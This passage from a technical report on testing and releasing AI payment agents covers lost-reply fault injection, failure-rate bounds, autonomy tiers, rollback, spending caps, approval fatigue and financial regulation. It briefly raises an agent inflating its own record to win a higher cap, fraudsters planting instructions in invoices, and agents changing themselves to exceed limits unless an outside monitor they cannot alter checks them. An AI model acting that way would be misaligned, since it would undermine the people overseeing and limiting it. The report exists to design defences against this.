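The models reached these results in very different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in 30 runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra usually looked too late. Small changes to the interface also affected the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number that read it fell from 61 of 115 to 18, none of them in time. All 115 accepted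 the false report, up from 76.

Suppose the test bank reports an order as accepted but silently discards it, and the invoice agent tells the supplier that the money has arrived. The record of the run should include when a lookup could have revealed the missing payment, when the agent made one, and when it first acted as though the payment had been made. If the agent never looked, the company can have ordinary software do it. If the agent saw that the payment was missing and still closed the invoice, another lookup won't help, and software should control when an invoice closes. If no lookup could have revealed the problem, the company needs better information from the bank.

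He et al. also distinguish prevention, revision and repair. An agent prevents the error if it checks before telling the supplier anything. If it corrects its statement later, that is revision, but the supplier may already have shipped the goods, and only evidence from outside the agent can show whether anyone has repaired the consequences. In the airline test, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer accepted the false report at the end, while 14 of the 17 that saw it in time still accepted it. A test that looked only at the final message would rate the late group as better, even though its customers had already received false information.

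Automatic judges can't yet replace this record. Of the two general methods that He and colleagues adapted to all four faults, the better one located the first mistaken use of false information in 51% of the relevant runs. It recognised at least 90% of the cases in which contrary evidence appeared in the transcript, but only 9% of the cases in which no such evidence appeared. For payments, the tester can avoid much of this problem by comparing timestamps in the agent's log with the test bank's books.

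### What a clean result proves

Suppose the invoice agent goes through 200 runs in which the reply disappears after the payment, and never pays twice. Its true rate of double payment could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

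*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With a true rate above this bound, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean.

| Independent runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These bounds apply to each lost reply, not to each invoice. At a failure rate of 1.5%, ten lost replies would cause 0.15 double payments on average, but an outage that loses 200 replies at once could cause three, totalling 37,200 euros.

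Each fault also needs enough runs of its own. If the company spreads 200 runs evenly over the eight faults in the test plan, each fault gets 25 runs and a bound of 11.3%. Lowering all eight bounds to 0.1% would take about 24,000 runs. The company may reasonably use most of its runs on faults that can move money twice and fewer on those that only delay a payment.

One double payment in 200 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 2.4%. If the developers fix the cause, they have to restart the count, because the earlier clean runs tested different software. The company also can't repeat the test until the agent passes and ignore the earlier attempts. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.5% has about a 5% chance of passing a 200-run test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

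### Why repeated inputs weaken the evidence

The formula assumes that each run is an independent chance for the agent to fail. If a company uses ten invoices 20 times each, the repetitions may show little beyond the agent's ability to handle those ten. Xu's recovery study has the same weakness because it reuses 24 cases.

A standard approximation shows how much the repetition can matter. With *n* runs in total, *m* runs for each invoice and a correlation ρ between the results for the same invoice, the effective number of independent runs is

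effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.5 between repetitions, 200 runs on ten invoices are equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 15%. If every repetition gives the same result as the first, the 200 runs are equivalent to only ten, and the bound is about 26%. The company can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so it can't assume that the repetitions were independent.

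The company can learn more from the same number of runs by varying the supplier, the amount, the currency, the number of payments in progress, the exact moment of the crash and the wording of the request. In ReliabilityBench, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta rephrased the tasks and added irrelevant details or corrections. The cases should also resemble the company's real work, because it would learn little about foreign payments from 3,000 different domestic invoices.

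### From a test bank to a real one

Even a large and varied test measures recovery only with the test bank. That bank may update its payment list at once, while the real one takes minutes. It may keep every idempotency key for the whole test, so a retry never arrives after the key has expired. It may have no weekends, fraud checks or overnight maintenance, and its suppliers may always agree to return money. The operator should compare these features with the real bank's documentation and with replies recorded during normal use, then change the test to include the differences.

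The mix of faults also needs adjusting. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on reported incidents, so it reflects how often developers complain about each kind of fault rather than how often it occurs in operation. A company can measure its own rate of lost and delayed replies from its logs, though the rarest faults may not appear there.

Faults on a live system often arrive together. If a bank outage affects 200 invoices, the recovery software may send 200 lookups at once, reach the bank's rate limit and get no answers. Testing the invoices one at a time would not reveal this. The plan should include a run in which the replies to many payments are lost at once and the bank limits lookups during recovery.

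Before paying suppliers, the company can repeat a few tests by transferring one euro between two of its own accounts at the real bank. It can cause faults without interfering with the bank's systems by stopping its own software after sending an order or by discarding the bank's reply on the company's network. Gupta warns against injecting faults into production systems without authorisation. These tests can check whether references, keys and payment lists work as expected, but a handful of transfers is too few to establish a failure rate of 0.1%.

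The results also become outdated as the model, the agent's software or the bank's interface changes. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written limits on disruption and recovery time for each scenario. A payment operator should also repeat the relevant tests after any change to how the agent sends, records or looks up a payment, since a new fault could otherwise remain for weeks until the next monthly test.

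## Deciding when an agent may handle more money

Test results don't by themselves tell a company how much money an agent should handle. Suppose the invoice agent pays correctly in 198 of 200 tests with lost replies and pays twice in the other two. A manager who wants to let it pay without approval could argue that 99% is good enough, especially if nobody had agreed on a pass mark. The company should therefore write its release criterion before it sees the results. For payments of up to 1,000 euros, the criterion might contain:

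- minimum results, such as no duplicate payments in 3,000 varied tests and a final ledger entry for every payment
- a scope, such as euro transfers to approved suppliers through one named bank
- an expiry date, such as three months after the tests
- a list of changes that require new tests, such as a new model or a new version of the bank's interface

The scope keeps the company from using results for euro transfers to justify dollar wires. The expiry date protects against unnoticed changes, such as the bank updating its payment list more slowly.

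### Minimums that a good average cannot offset

If the company combines an agent's success rate, speed and cost into a single score, one duplicate payment barely changes the score. A separate pass-or-fail rule against duplicate payments would block the release however good the other results were.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared these two approaches for coding agents, where the risky action was changing a file. Three detectors each reported whether a proposed change broke a rule. Under the pass-or-fail approach, software blocked the change if any detector found a violation. Under the scoring approach, the software added weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for the violations found and blocked the change only if the total reached 0.6. With these settings, which came from a software vendor's published example, no single violation could block a change.

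The table shows how many harmful changes each approach let through.

| Approach | Changes to block (63) | Changes that needed a person's review (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Score, vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 |
| Score, best settings found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column overstate how well the detectors work, because Zabolotnii improved the detectors after the first run and then tested them on the same cases. In the first run, the pass-or-fail approach let through seven of the 24 changes that needed review.

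Scoring can work as well as pass-or-fail minimums, but only with a low enough threshold. Zabolotnii proves that when each detector gives a yes-or-no answer and sometimes finds a violation that the others don't, the two approaches always agree if and only if

0 < threshold ≤ smallest weight

At such a threshold, one violation is enough to block the change, so good results elsewhere can't offset it.

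Neither approach can block a violation that no detector finds. An OpenAI model wrote 124 further cases without seeing the detectors, and both approaches let through 35 of the 79 violations among them. After Zabolotnii excluded violations that the detectors weren't designed to find and corrected two errors in the test setup, both still let through 16 of 62, or 26%. A release criterion can likewise miss failures that the test plan doesn't cover. If the plan doesn't include late payments, an agent could meet every minimum and still pay twice whenever the bank is slow.

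In a final experiment, Zabolotnii's full design and a conventional system with the same features both matched two AI judges' labels on all 72 attempted actions. The study therefore supports strict minimums but doesn't show that this design is better than other careful ones. All the cases were artificial, and none involved payments.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose giving each deployed agent an Agent Reliability Profile that records minimums, scope, expiry and retest rules. The profile is a working draft circulated for comment. It records the classes of action the agent may take, the setting it works in, the controls around it and its autonomy tier. The tiers differ in what the agent does alone and in who or what takes over when it can't continue. The examples below apply the tiers to the invoice agent.

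| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | None needed, since a person does the work | Lists the invoices due this week |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, at all times | Fills in one payment form on request |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, at all times | Prepares a batch and waits for approval of each payment |
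| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handover | Pays routine invoices and asks about unclear ones |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system itself, by entering a tested safe state | Pays small invoices overnight |

An agent gets the status U, for unprofiled, if nobody has specified its limits or its fallback. The company must then specify what is missing, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

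At T3, the main danger is the handover from the agent to a person. If the invoice agent asks for help at 17:00 on Friday and nobody answers until Monday, the company needs to know what the agent does in between. Hsu and colleagues would measure this, along with how long a person takes to acknowledge the request and gain competent control, and what information reaches that person.

At T4, nobody is waiting to take over, so the company has to define a safe state and show that the system reaches it. For the invoice agent, a safe state could mean that the software sends no new orders, marks every unconfirmed order as unknown, preserves the ledger and alerts a person. The evidence should show that the system can stop dangerous actions, limit damage, preserve important data, roll back changes and recover fully. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent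 whose human fallback is unreliable. That is plausible for payments, because software can block a second transfer overnight more dependably than an accountant who is off duty.

The draft also separates three levels of assurance. A Level 1 profile summarises the company's own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. For Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment. For Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. Each part of the profile can have a different level, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

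headline level = min(tier, setting, actions, controls)

If an outside firm has tested the agent's payment limits but the company has only documented its approval process, the headline level is Level 1. A Level 1 profile can help a company list its agents, but it contains no new evidence of recovery. A company should therefore require at least Level 2 before its agent moves money without approval.

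A failed minimum blocks the profile even if average performance is high. Each profile has an expiry date, which is one month away in the draft's two full examples. Changes that can end it sooner include work in a new setting, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change to the model or its software that could alter the tested behaviour. In one example, a bank's agent investigates payment problems. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

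An agent can also change without a new release. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes saved memories, learned skills and new sub-agents among the changes that can make a permission outdated. If the invoice agent saves a note that one bank's timeouts are always harmless, it may start resending payments it would previously have checked. The company should either keep such notes out of payment decisions or treat them as changes that require a retest.

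The draft leaves the operator to define much of the recovery criterion. It includes recovery success and time to safety as measures but sets no pass marks for them, and it lists the number of test repetitions as an open question. None of its worked profiles covers an agent that makes payments. Hsu and colleagues have not yet compiled profiles for real deployments, so nobody knows whether a good profile predicts fewer incidents.

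### Releasing in stages and rolling back

After an agent meets the criterion, the company can limit the damage from problems the tests missed by giving the new version only part of the work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one recommended order: replaying past cases, testing in isolation, a small live release called a canary, independent review and then wider release. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers financial applications, recommends shadow mode for high-impact work. In shadow mode, the agent processes real cases but its decisions have no effect.

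AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new version of an agent's instructions, permissions or decision limits on 5% to 10% of traffic. If quality falls, an automated workflow should restore a known good version in under five minutes, and the team should practise this every quarter. The restored version should be one that the team has deliberately marked as reliable, because the version immediately before the faulty one might be only an hour old and just as bad.

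A small live release, or canary, is a poor test of recovery because it encounters few interruptions. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day and 1% of them are interrupted. A new version with 5% to 10% of the traffic would handle 50 to 100 payments a day and encounter an interruption every one or two days. Reaching 200 interruptions would take 200 to 400 days, while a tester could inject that many in an afternoon. A canary is better at finding common problems, such as a supplier's invoice format that the agent misreads.

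Rolling back an agent's instructions doesn't return money. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, treats rollback as a recovery procedure that the company has to test. The procedure may have to restore earlier settings, tool versions and routing, and check that the old version can still read data saved by the new one. It may also need compensating transactions for actions outside the system. Lonkar advises companies to identify irreversible actions before release and to consider shadow mode or human approval instead of live execution for agents that can change records.

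A quarterly exercise for the invoice agent should include payments in progress. The tester could start ten payments at the test bank, discard the replies to three of them and roll back to the older version. That version should find all ten in the ledger, find out whether the three payments without replies went through, and pay nobody twice. An exercise that restored only the old prompt could finish within five minutes and miss a ledger format that the old version can't read.

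Lonkar also requires an explicit stop condition, a person or system with authority to stop the release, and a candidate that can't change itself during the trial. A candidate that changed itself would no longer be the version that passed the tests.

If the company compares each version only with the previous one and accepts a loss of one percentage point in the recovery rate each time, ten updates can lower the rate by ten points without any of them failing. Lonkar's design instead compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version. When the company replaces the reference, it has to test the new one against the old and add the tolerated loss to a running total.

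### Why the cap follows the worst case

The interrupted payments also show why an average loss is the wrong basis for a spending cap. Suppose each of the 1,000 daily payments is for 500 euros. If 1% are interrupted and the agent mishandles at most 1.5% of those, about the upper bound after 200 clean tests, the expected error is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.015 × 500 euros = 75 euros a day

This is at most about one mishandled payment a week, a loss that many companies could absorb.

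The calculation covers interruptions that affect separate payments. But all 1,000 payments use the same software, ledger and bank connection. Suppose the company restores its ledger from a copy that lacks yesterday's payments, and the agent pays all of yesterday's invoices again with new keys. The amount at risk is then

1,000 × 500 euros = 500,000 euros

The larger figure matters even if such a fault is very rare. If a shared fault occurred once every 6,667 days, or about 18 years, the expected loss from shared faults would also be 75 euros a day. To show by testing alone that the rate was no higher, the company would need about 20,000 clean, independent simulated days. Even with that evidence, it might not survive losing 500,000 euros in one morning.

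Several agents can also share a fault. Hsu and colleagues give the example of agents that are built on one platform and all inherit overly broad permissions. Separate profiles of these agents could fail to reveal the fault.

The company should therefore base the cap on the loss it can bear, not on the agent's average error. If it can bear a loss of 20,000 euros, it could limit the agent to 20,000 euros in payments that separate software has not yet reconciled with the bank. At 500 euros per payment, the agent could send 40 payments, and would send the next 40 only after the software had matched the earlier ones to approved invoices. If each round takes 15 minutes, the company can still make all 1,000 payments in 25 rounds, or 6 hours and 15 minutes.

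This limit works only if reconciliation is quick and doesn't depend on the faulty ledger. The reconciliation software needs its own copy of the approved invoices, including those already paid. If the bank's confirmations arrive a day later, the same cap allows only 20,000 euros a day, and the company has to accept a larger possible loss or have people approve payments beyond that amount. The limit also has to be outside the agent's control, for example by using a prefunded account.

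A good record should not raise this cap automatically. If it did, an agent could help to justify raising its own cap, since it produces much of the record. Ten thousand correctly paid invoices also don't show what the agent will do when an invoice contains hidden instructions from a fraudster. Zhang and Zhang propose a fixed ceiling that only a new decision by the user can raise. Evidence from the agent's work can determine how much authority below the ceiling is active. They prove that an agent then can't exceed the ceiling by changing itself, provided that an outside monitor checks every protected action correctly and the agent can't alter the monitor.

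### An illustrative ladder

A company could combine the tests, caps and rollback exercises in a ladder like the one below, where each step also requires everything from earlier steps. The ladder is an illustration, not a published standard, and all its numbers are invented.

| Step | What the agent may do | Recovery evidence needed first | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Read invoices and bank records | It reports missing or outdated bank data as unknown in tests | Its credentials turn out to allow changes |
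| 2. Drafts for approval | Prepare payments that software sends after a person approves them | In 500 crash tests, no approval leads to two payments, even after a restore | An approval works twice, or reviewers miss planted errors |
| 3. Small refunds | Refund up to 50 euros each and 1,000 euros a day | In 500 tests with lost replies, no duplicate refunds, and a person receives every unresolved case | One duplicate refund, or one refund missing from the ledger |
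| 4. Capped payments to approved payees | Pay up to 1,000 euros each, with at most 20,000 euros unreconciled | 3,000 tests without a duplicate, a simulated bank outage and a successful rollback with payments in progress | One duplicate payment, an unexplained difference from the bank's books or a late reconciliation |
| 5. Wider authority | Use a higher limit, new payees or a new payment type, one change at a time | New tests for that change, six months of reconciled payments and tests by an independent assessor | Any earlier trigger, an expired test or a change that requires a retest |

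Even the first step requires a recovery test, because staff may pay an invoice again by hand if the agent wrongly reports it as unpaid.

The agent is allowed to issue refunds before payments because the amounts are small, not because refunds are easy to reverse. The daily limit of 1,000 euros keeps losses from duplicate refunds bearable while the company learns how often replies go missing in live use.

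At step 4, the 12,400-euro invoice would still need a person's approval. The agent could pay the 500-euro invoices by itself, but it couldn't add a supplier or change an account number. At step 5, the company changes one thing at a time so that it can find the cause if something goes wrong. A dollar wire to a new supplier would combine a new payee, a new currency and a new payment type, so most of the earlier evidence wouldn't apply.

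The same step can fall into different autonomy tiers. The agent at step 3 works at T3 if a person is available to resolve unclear refunds. If refunds continue overnight with nobody available, it works at T4 and needs a tested safe state.

### Moving an agent back

Demoting an agent to a lower level of authority should be faster than promoting it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposed framework for expanding an agent's autonomy skill by skill, promotion requires both evidence and a recorded human decision, but demotion is automatic when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) also proposes automatic demotion for coding agents, for example when a model upgrade worsens their test results. Faster demotion suits payments because an unnecessary demotion delays some invoices, while a late one can let the agent send more money to the wrong place.

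The lower limit must also apply to payments already in the queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that queues an order just before its limit falls. If the software treats the queued order as approved, it will carry out a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make. Shajari's system gives each set of permissions a version number. If version 42 is in force at the final check, an order approved under version 41 fails and needs a new authorisation. Shajari tested this only with simulated trades.

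For the invoice agent, the check has to come immediately before the software sends the order to the bank. Before anyone resumes payments, the company should reconcile any orders already sent.

Demotion doesn't help if the fault lies in software that the lower step also uses. Suppose a faulty retry rule makes the agent pay an invoice twice at step 4. If the company moves the agent back to step 2, a person will approve each payment, but the same software may still send it twice. The company should first stop all payments through that software, including approved ones, and then decide which step is safe.

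An incident should also limit the agent until someone has resolved it. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) describes SAGE-Fin, a control system for financial agents whose execution modes range from blocked through simulated trades to small live trades. An incident lowers the highest mode available for the affected activity until someone clears the incident. A strong trading signal can't make up for missing checks, and a live trade without an estimate of how far the price may move during execution becomes a simulated trade.

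SAGE-Fin's prototype gave the specified answer in all 616 test cases. Tang and colleagues wrote those cases themselves, and they describe the result as showing that the prototype follows its design, not as independent evidence of safety. A digital-asset company has used the part that checks replies to customers, and an internal review was positive, but that deployment doesn't test the part that controls trades.

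### Whether human approval is enough

A company might avoid much of this work by having a person approve every payment. The approver can catch a wrong supplier or amount, but approval happens before the payment is sent, so it can't prevent a duplicate when the reply is lost and the agent retries. Having the finance manager approve the retry too helps only if the request shows that the first payment may have gone through, because a manager who sees only an unpaid invoice knows less than the agent does.

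Reviewers may also approve by reflex. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared reviews of AI-written code by how much experience the reviewer had with such work. Between the tenth of reviews with the least experienced reviewers and the tenth with the most experienced, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviews by the more experienced group took longer, which might mean that they read more closely or that they had a longer queue. These rates alone don't show that reviewers missed more errors, because the agents' code could also have improved.

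Frequent approval requests can lead people to stop reviewing them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

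The workload for payments would be similar. Reviewing 1,000 payments a day at one minute each would take almost 17 hours, the work of more than two full-time employees. A company under pressure to save that time is likely to shorten the reviews.

Hsu and colleagues therefore classify an agent by how people actually review its actions. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything almost at once, an agent set up as T2 counts as T3. They suggest planting harmless but clearly wrong proposals, blocking them before they take effect and counting how many the reviewers catch. For payments, one planted error could be a second request for an invoice that the bank has already paid. Even if reviewers caught all 20 of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate for such errors could still be as high as about 14%, so approval should supplement the caps and recovery tests rather than replace them.

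### What strict criteria cost

Strict criteria can keep useful agents and updates out of service. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed updates for each combination of sample size and evaluator bias. About half the updates were improvements and the rest were harmful. An update passed only if the evidence showed a meaningful improvement even after allowing for an evaluator that might score it too generously.

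With 5,000 test samples and 5,000 correction samples per measure, the strict rule accepted no harmful updates but only 52.6% to 76.2% of good ones. With 20,000 of each, it accepted every good update. The simulated improvements were large, so detecting smaller ones would require more samples.

Dropping the correction saved work but could let harmful updates through. When the evaluator's scores were 0.25 points too high on a scale from 0 to 1, the uncorrected rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series. When the correction came from unrepresentative data, even the strict rule accepted a harmful update in every series. A payment company has the same problem if its test bank is less strict than the real one. Lonkar's simulation used artificial scores and no real agent. It didn't test live releases or rollback, so it shows the downside of strict statistics but not whether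 the recovery procedure works.

A rough calculation can help a company decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the agent saves two euros of staff time on each of 1,000 daily payments. A 30-day delay costs 60,000 euros. If one shared fault could lose 500,000 euros, the delay pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 12 percentage points:

60,000 / 500,000 = 0.12

With a reliable cap of 20,000 euros, the delay would cost three times as much as the fault it was meant to prevent. Releasing an agent earlier and with less evidence is therefore easier to justify when its cap is low. This is why the ladder requires 500 tests for small refunds and 3,000 for larger payments.

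The company can also reduce how much it has to retest. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile from those that need only partial retesting or none. If ordinary software attaches the idempotency keys, writes the ledger and decides when to retry, a new model doesn't change that code, and the company can keep many of its crash-test results. It still has to retest the model's decisions, such as which invoice to pay and what to tell the supplier. If the model itself decides whether to retry, every new model or prompt requires the full set of recovery tests. AWS specifically warns against exempting prompt changes on the grounds that they involve no new code.

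## What regulators, card networks and banks require

A company can choose its own release criteria, but trading firms and banks must also meet legal ones. The three rules that matter most for agents that trade or pay are the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, the EU's standard on algorithmic trading (RTS 6), and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

| | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 | DORA |
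|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | US brokers and dealers with market access | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Most EU banks and other financial firms |
| Tests before release | Not mentioned | Required | Required for changes to computer systems |
| Limits on money at risk | Credit and capital thresholds | Limits on orders, positions and venues | None specific |
| Cancelling all open orders | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
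| Recovery tests | Not mentioned | Yearly | Yearly, and when critical systems change substantially |

All three apply to software in general, and none sets a test for an agent that can't determine whether its payment went through. None binds an ordinary company whose agent pays invoices, although DORA binds that company's bank.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running old code. The failure involved repeated orders, missing limits and a rollback that made things worse, although no AI was involved. The account below is based on the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

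Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues until the customer's order was filled. For a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new router code and activated it with a flag, a marker attached to an order. The same flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was filled, and didn't test Power Peg again.

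Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The staged release gave little protection, probably because the servers had no orders for the exchange's programme to process until it started on 1 August.

When trading opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, an average of about 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but the router never received that information.

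Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. The old version had been harmless only while no order carried the flag, so a rollback exercise for a payment agent should test the restored version on current inputs.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders, but Knight had no procedure for when staff should do so. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The main monitoring screen didn't display account limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

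Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks quoted live prices on a Monday using test data from a disaster recovery exercise the previous weekend. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but didn't consider more broadly how to stop erroneous orders. A company that tests a payment agent's recovery should confirm that all test balances, accounts and keys are gone before live work resumes.

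Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, limits and incident response.

### What the market access rule covers

The federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or give others access to one. They must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. They must also have controls reasonably designed to reject duplicate orders and orders of an abnormal price or size. Each firm must control these financial checks itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule.

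The duplicate check could catch an agent that resends a stock order after a timeout. It is weaker than an idempotency key because the broker has to guess from the order's details whether the investor meant to buy twice. If an agent changes the quantity from 1,000 shares to 990 on its second attempt, the order may no longer look like a repeat.

In the Knight case, the SEC treated software deployment and incident response as part of the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access, although the rule doesn't mention software releases, recovery tests or cancelling all open orders. The SEC found that a written requirement for a second person to check the installation could have prevented the losses. A US broker that released a trading agent without any deployment controls would therefore risk breaking the rule.

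The rule remains in use. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists failure to document the annual review among the shortcomings it has found. One firm, for example, kept no inventory of the systems and thresholds it had reviewed.

### Testing and limits under RTS 6

The EU's rules for automated trading come closer to a release criterion. RTS 6 (European Commission, 2016) requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm away from its live systems before deploying or substantially updating it. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the release. The testing method must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, works in stressed markets and lets the firm switch it off when necessary.

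Before deployment, the firm must also limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the published form of RTS 6, calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has already worked well at another venue. The law requires these limits on exposure, but each firm chooses its own figures.

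Several other duties resemble controls that would suit a payment agent:

- Orders count towards the firm's limits as soon as it sends them, so a lost confirmation doesn't free up room for another order.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- The firm must reconcile its trading logs with records from venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where those parties supply the data in real time.
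- Monitoring software must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2017), considers it essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected. Cancelling unexecuted orders wouldn't have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades, and the router would have kept sending new orders until someone disconnected it. A payment operator likewise needs one control to cancel queued payments and another to stop the agent from creating more.

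Under RTS 6, a firm's recovery plans must cover events such as the loss or alteration of critical data, and include another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. Each year, the firm must test these arrangements and run stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. RTS 6 doesn't expressly tie the recovery test to a release, so a firm that tested its arrangements in January might deploy a new agent in March without repeating the test.

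### When an AI agent counts as algorithmic trading

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it addresses AI specifically. But if a computer determines an order's timing, price or quantity, the firm is normally engaged in algorithmic trading, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out. Adding a human approval step to its agent therefore doesn't exempt an EU investment firm from the testing rules.

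The briefing is non-binding, but it gives supervisors a common reading of the rules. It explains that firms have to retest after any material change, meaning one that may alter the system's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include:

- retraining a machine-learning component
- replacing an outside provider or data feed
- changing the logic of the kill function
- using the algorithm for new instruments or at new venues

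A new version of an agent's language model would probably count as a material change, since it can affect which orders the agent places. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can also add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that buys its trading software from another company remains fully responsible for meeting the rules.

When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects firms to check that the running total does not exceed the original order, even if each small order is within its own limit. This check would have caught Knight's fault, because the router's orders quickly exceeded what customers had asked for. An agent that pays an invoice in instalments needs a similar check against the invoice total.

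The briefing also distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A trader may override a soft block after a warning, but can't override a hard block on their own or get around it by splitting the order. A payment agent's cap on unreconciled payments should be a hard block, so that even the employee supervising the agent can't raise the cap during a run.

### Backup and restoration under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to most EU financial firms, including banks, payment institutions and investment firms. It covers their computer systems without singling out AI, so a bank's agent falls under it like other software. The strictest duties concern critical or important functions, which are those whose failure would materially impair the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. An agent that releases customers' payments would probably support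 such a function, while one that summarises internal meetings probably wouldn't.

Article 12 requires a bank to decide which data to back up and how often, based on how important the data are, and to test periodically that it can restore them. When the bank restores a backup on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. A bank whose agent could delete both the live data and every backup, as nearly happened at PocketOS, would struggle to meet these requirements.

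The same article requires a bank to check and reconcile its data during recovery to keep it accurate, including when the bank reconstructs data from outside parties. Of the three rules, this comes closest to requiring state reconstruction. A bank that restored its payment agent's ledger from an old copy would have to reconcile the ledger before relying on it.

Article 11 requires banks to test their recovery plans at least once a year and whenever they substantially change systems that support critical or important functions. Article 9 requires them to test and approve changes to their systems. A 2024 supplementing regulation also requires firms to have procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that fails. A bank that gave an agent authority to release payments would therefore have a strong legal reason to test recovery as part of the release.

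DORA doesn't prescribe a number of tests or a maximum rate of duplicate payments. A bank might restore its agent's database and consider the recovery plan tested without ever simulating a lost reply after a debit, a fault that can lead the agent to pay twice. The bank chooses which faults to inject and what counts as a pass, subject to its supervisor's view.

A bank that rents its language model from another company remains responsible for complying with DORA. If the model supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a plan for leaving the provider without disrupting its services. For a payment agent, this could mean keeping ordinary software or staff ready to reconcile and complete payments if the provider withdrew the model overnight.

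An ordinary company benefits only indirectly. Its bank has to restore accurate books after an outage, but it doesn't restore the company's action ledger or check whether the company's agent will resend an invoice payment.

### US and Singaporean guidance on AI

The US has no single equivalent of DORA for banks. Its April 2026 guidance on model risk management, SR 26-2, covers the checks a bank uses to find out whether its quantitative models are sound and suitable for their purpose, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank therefore can't treat compliance with SR 26-2 as evidence that its payment agent is ready for release.

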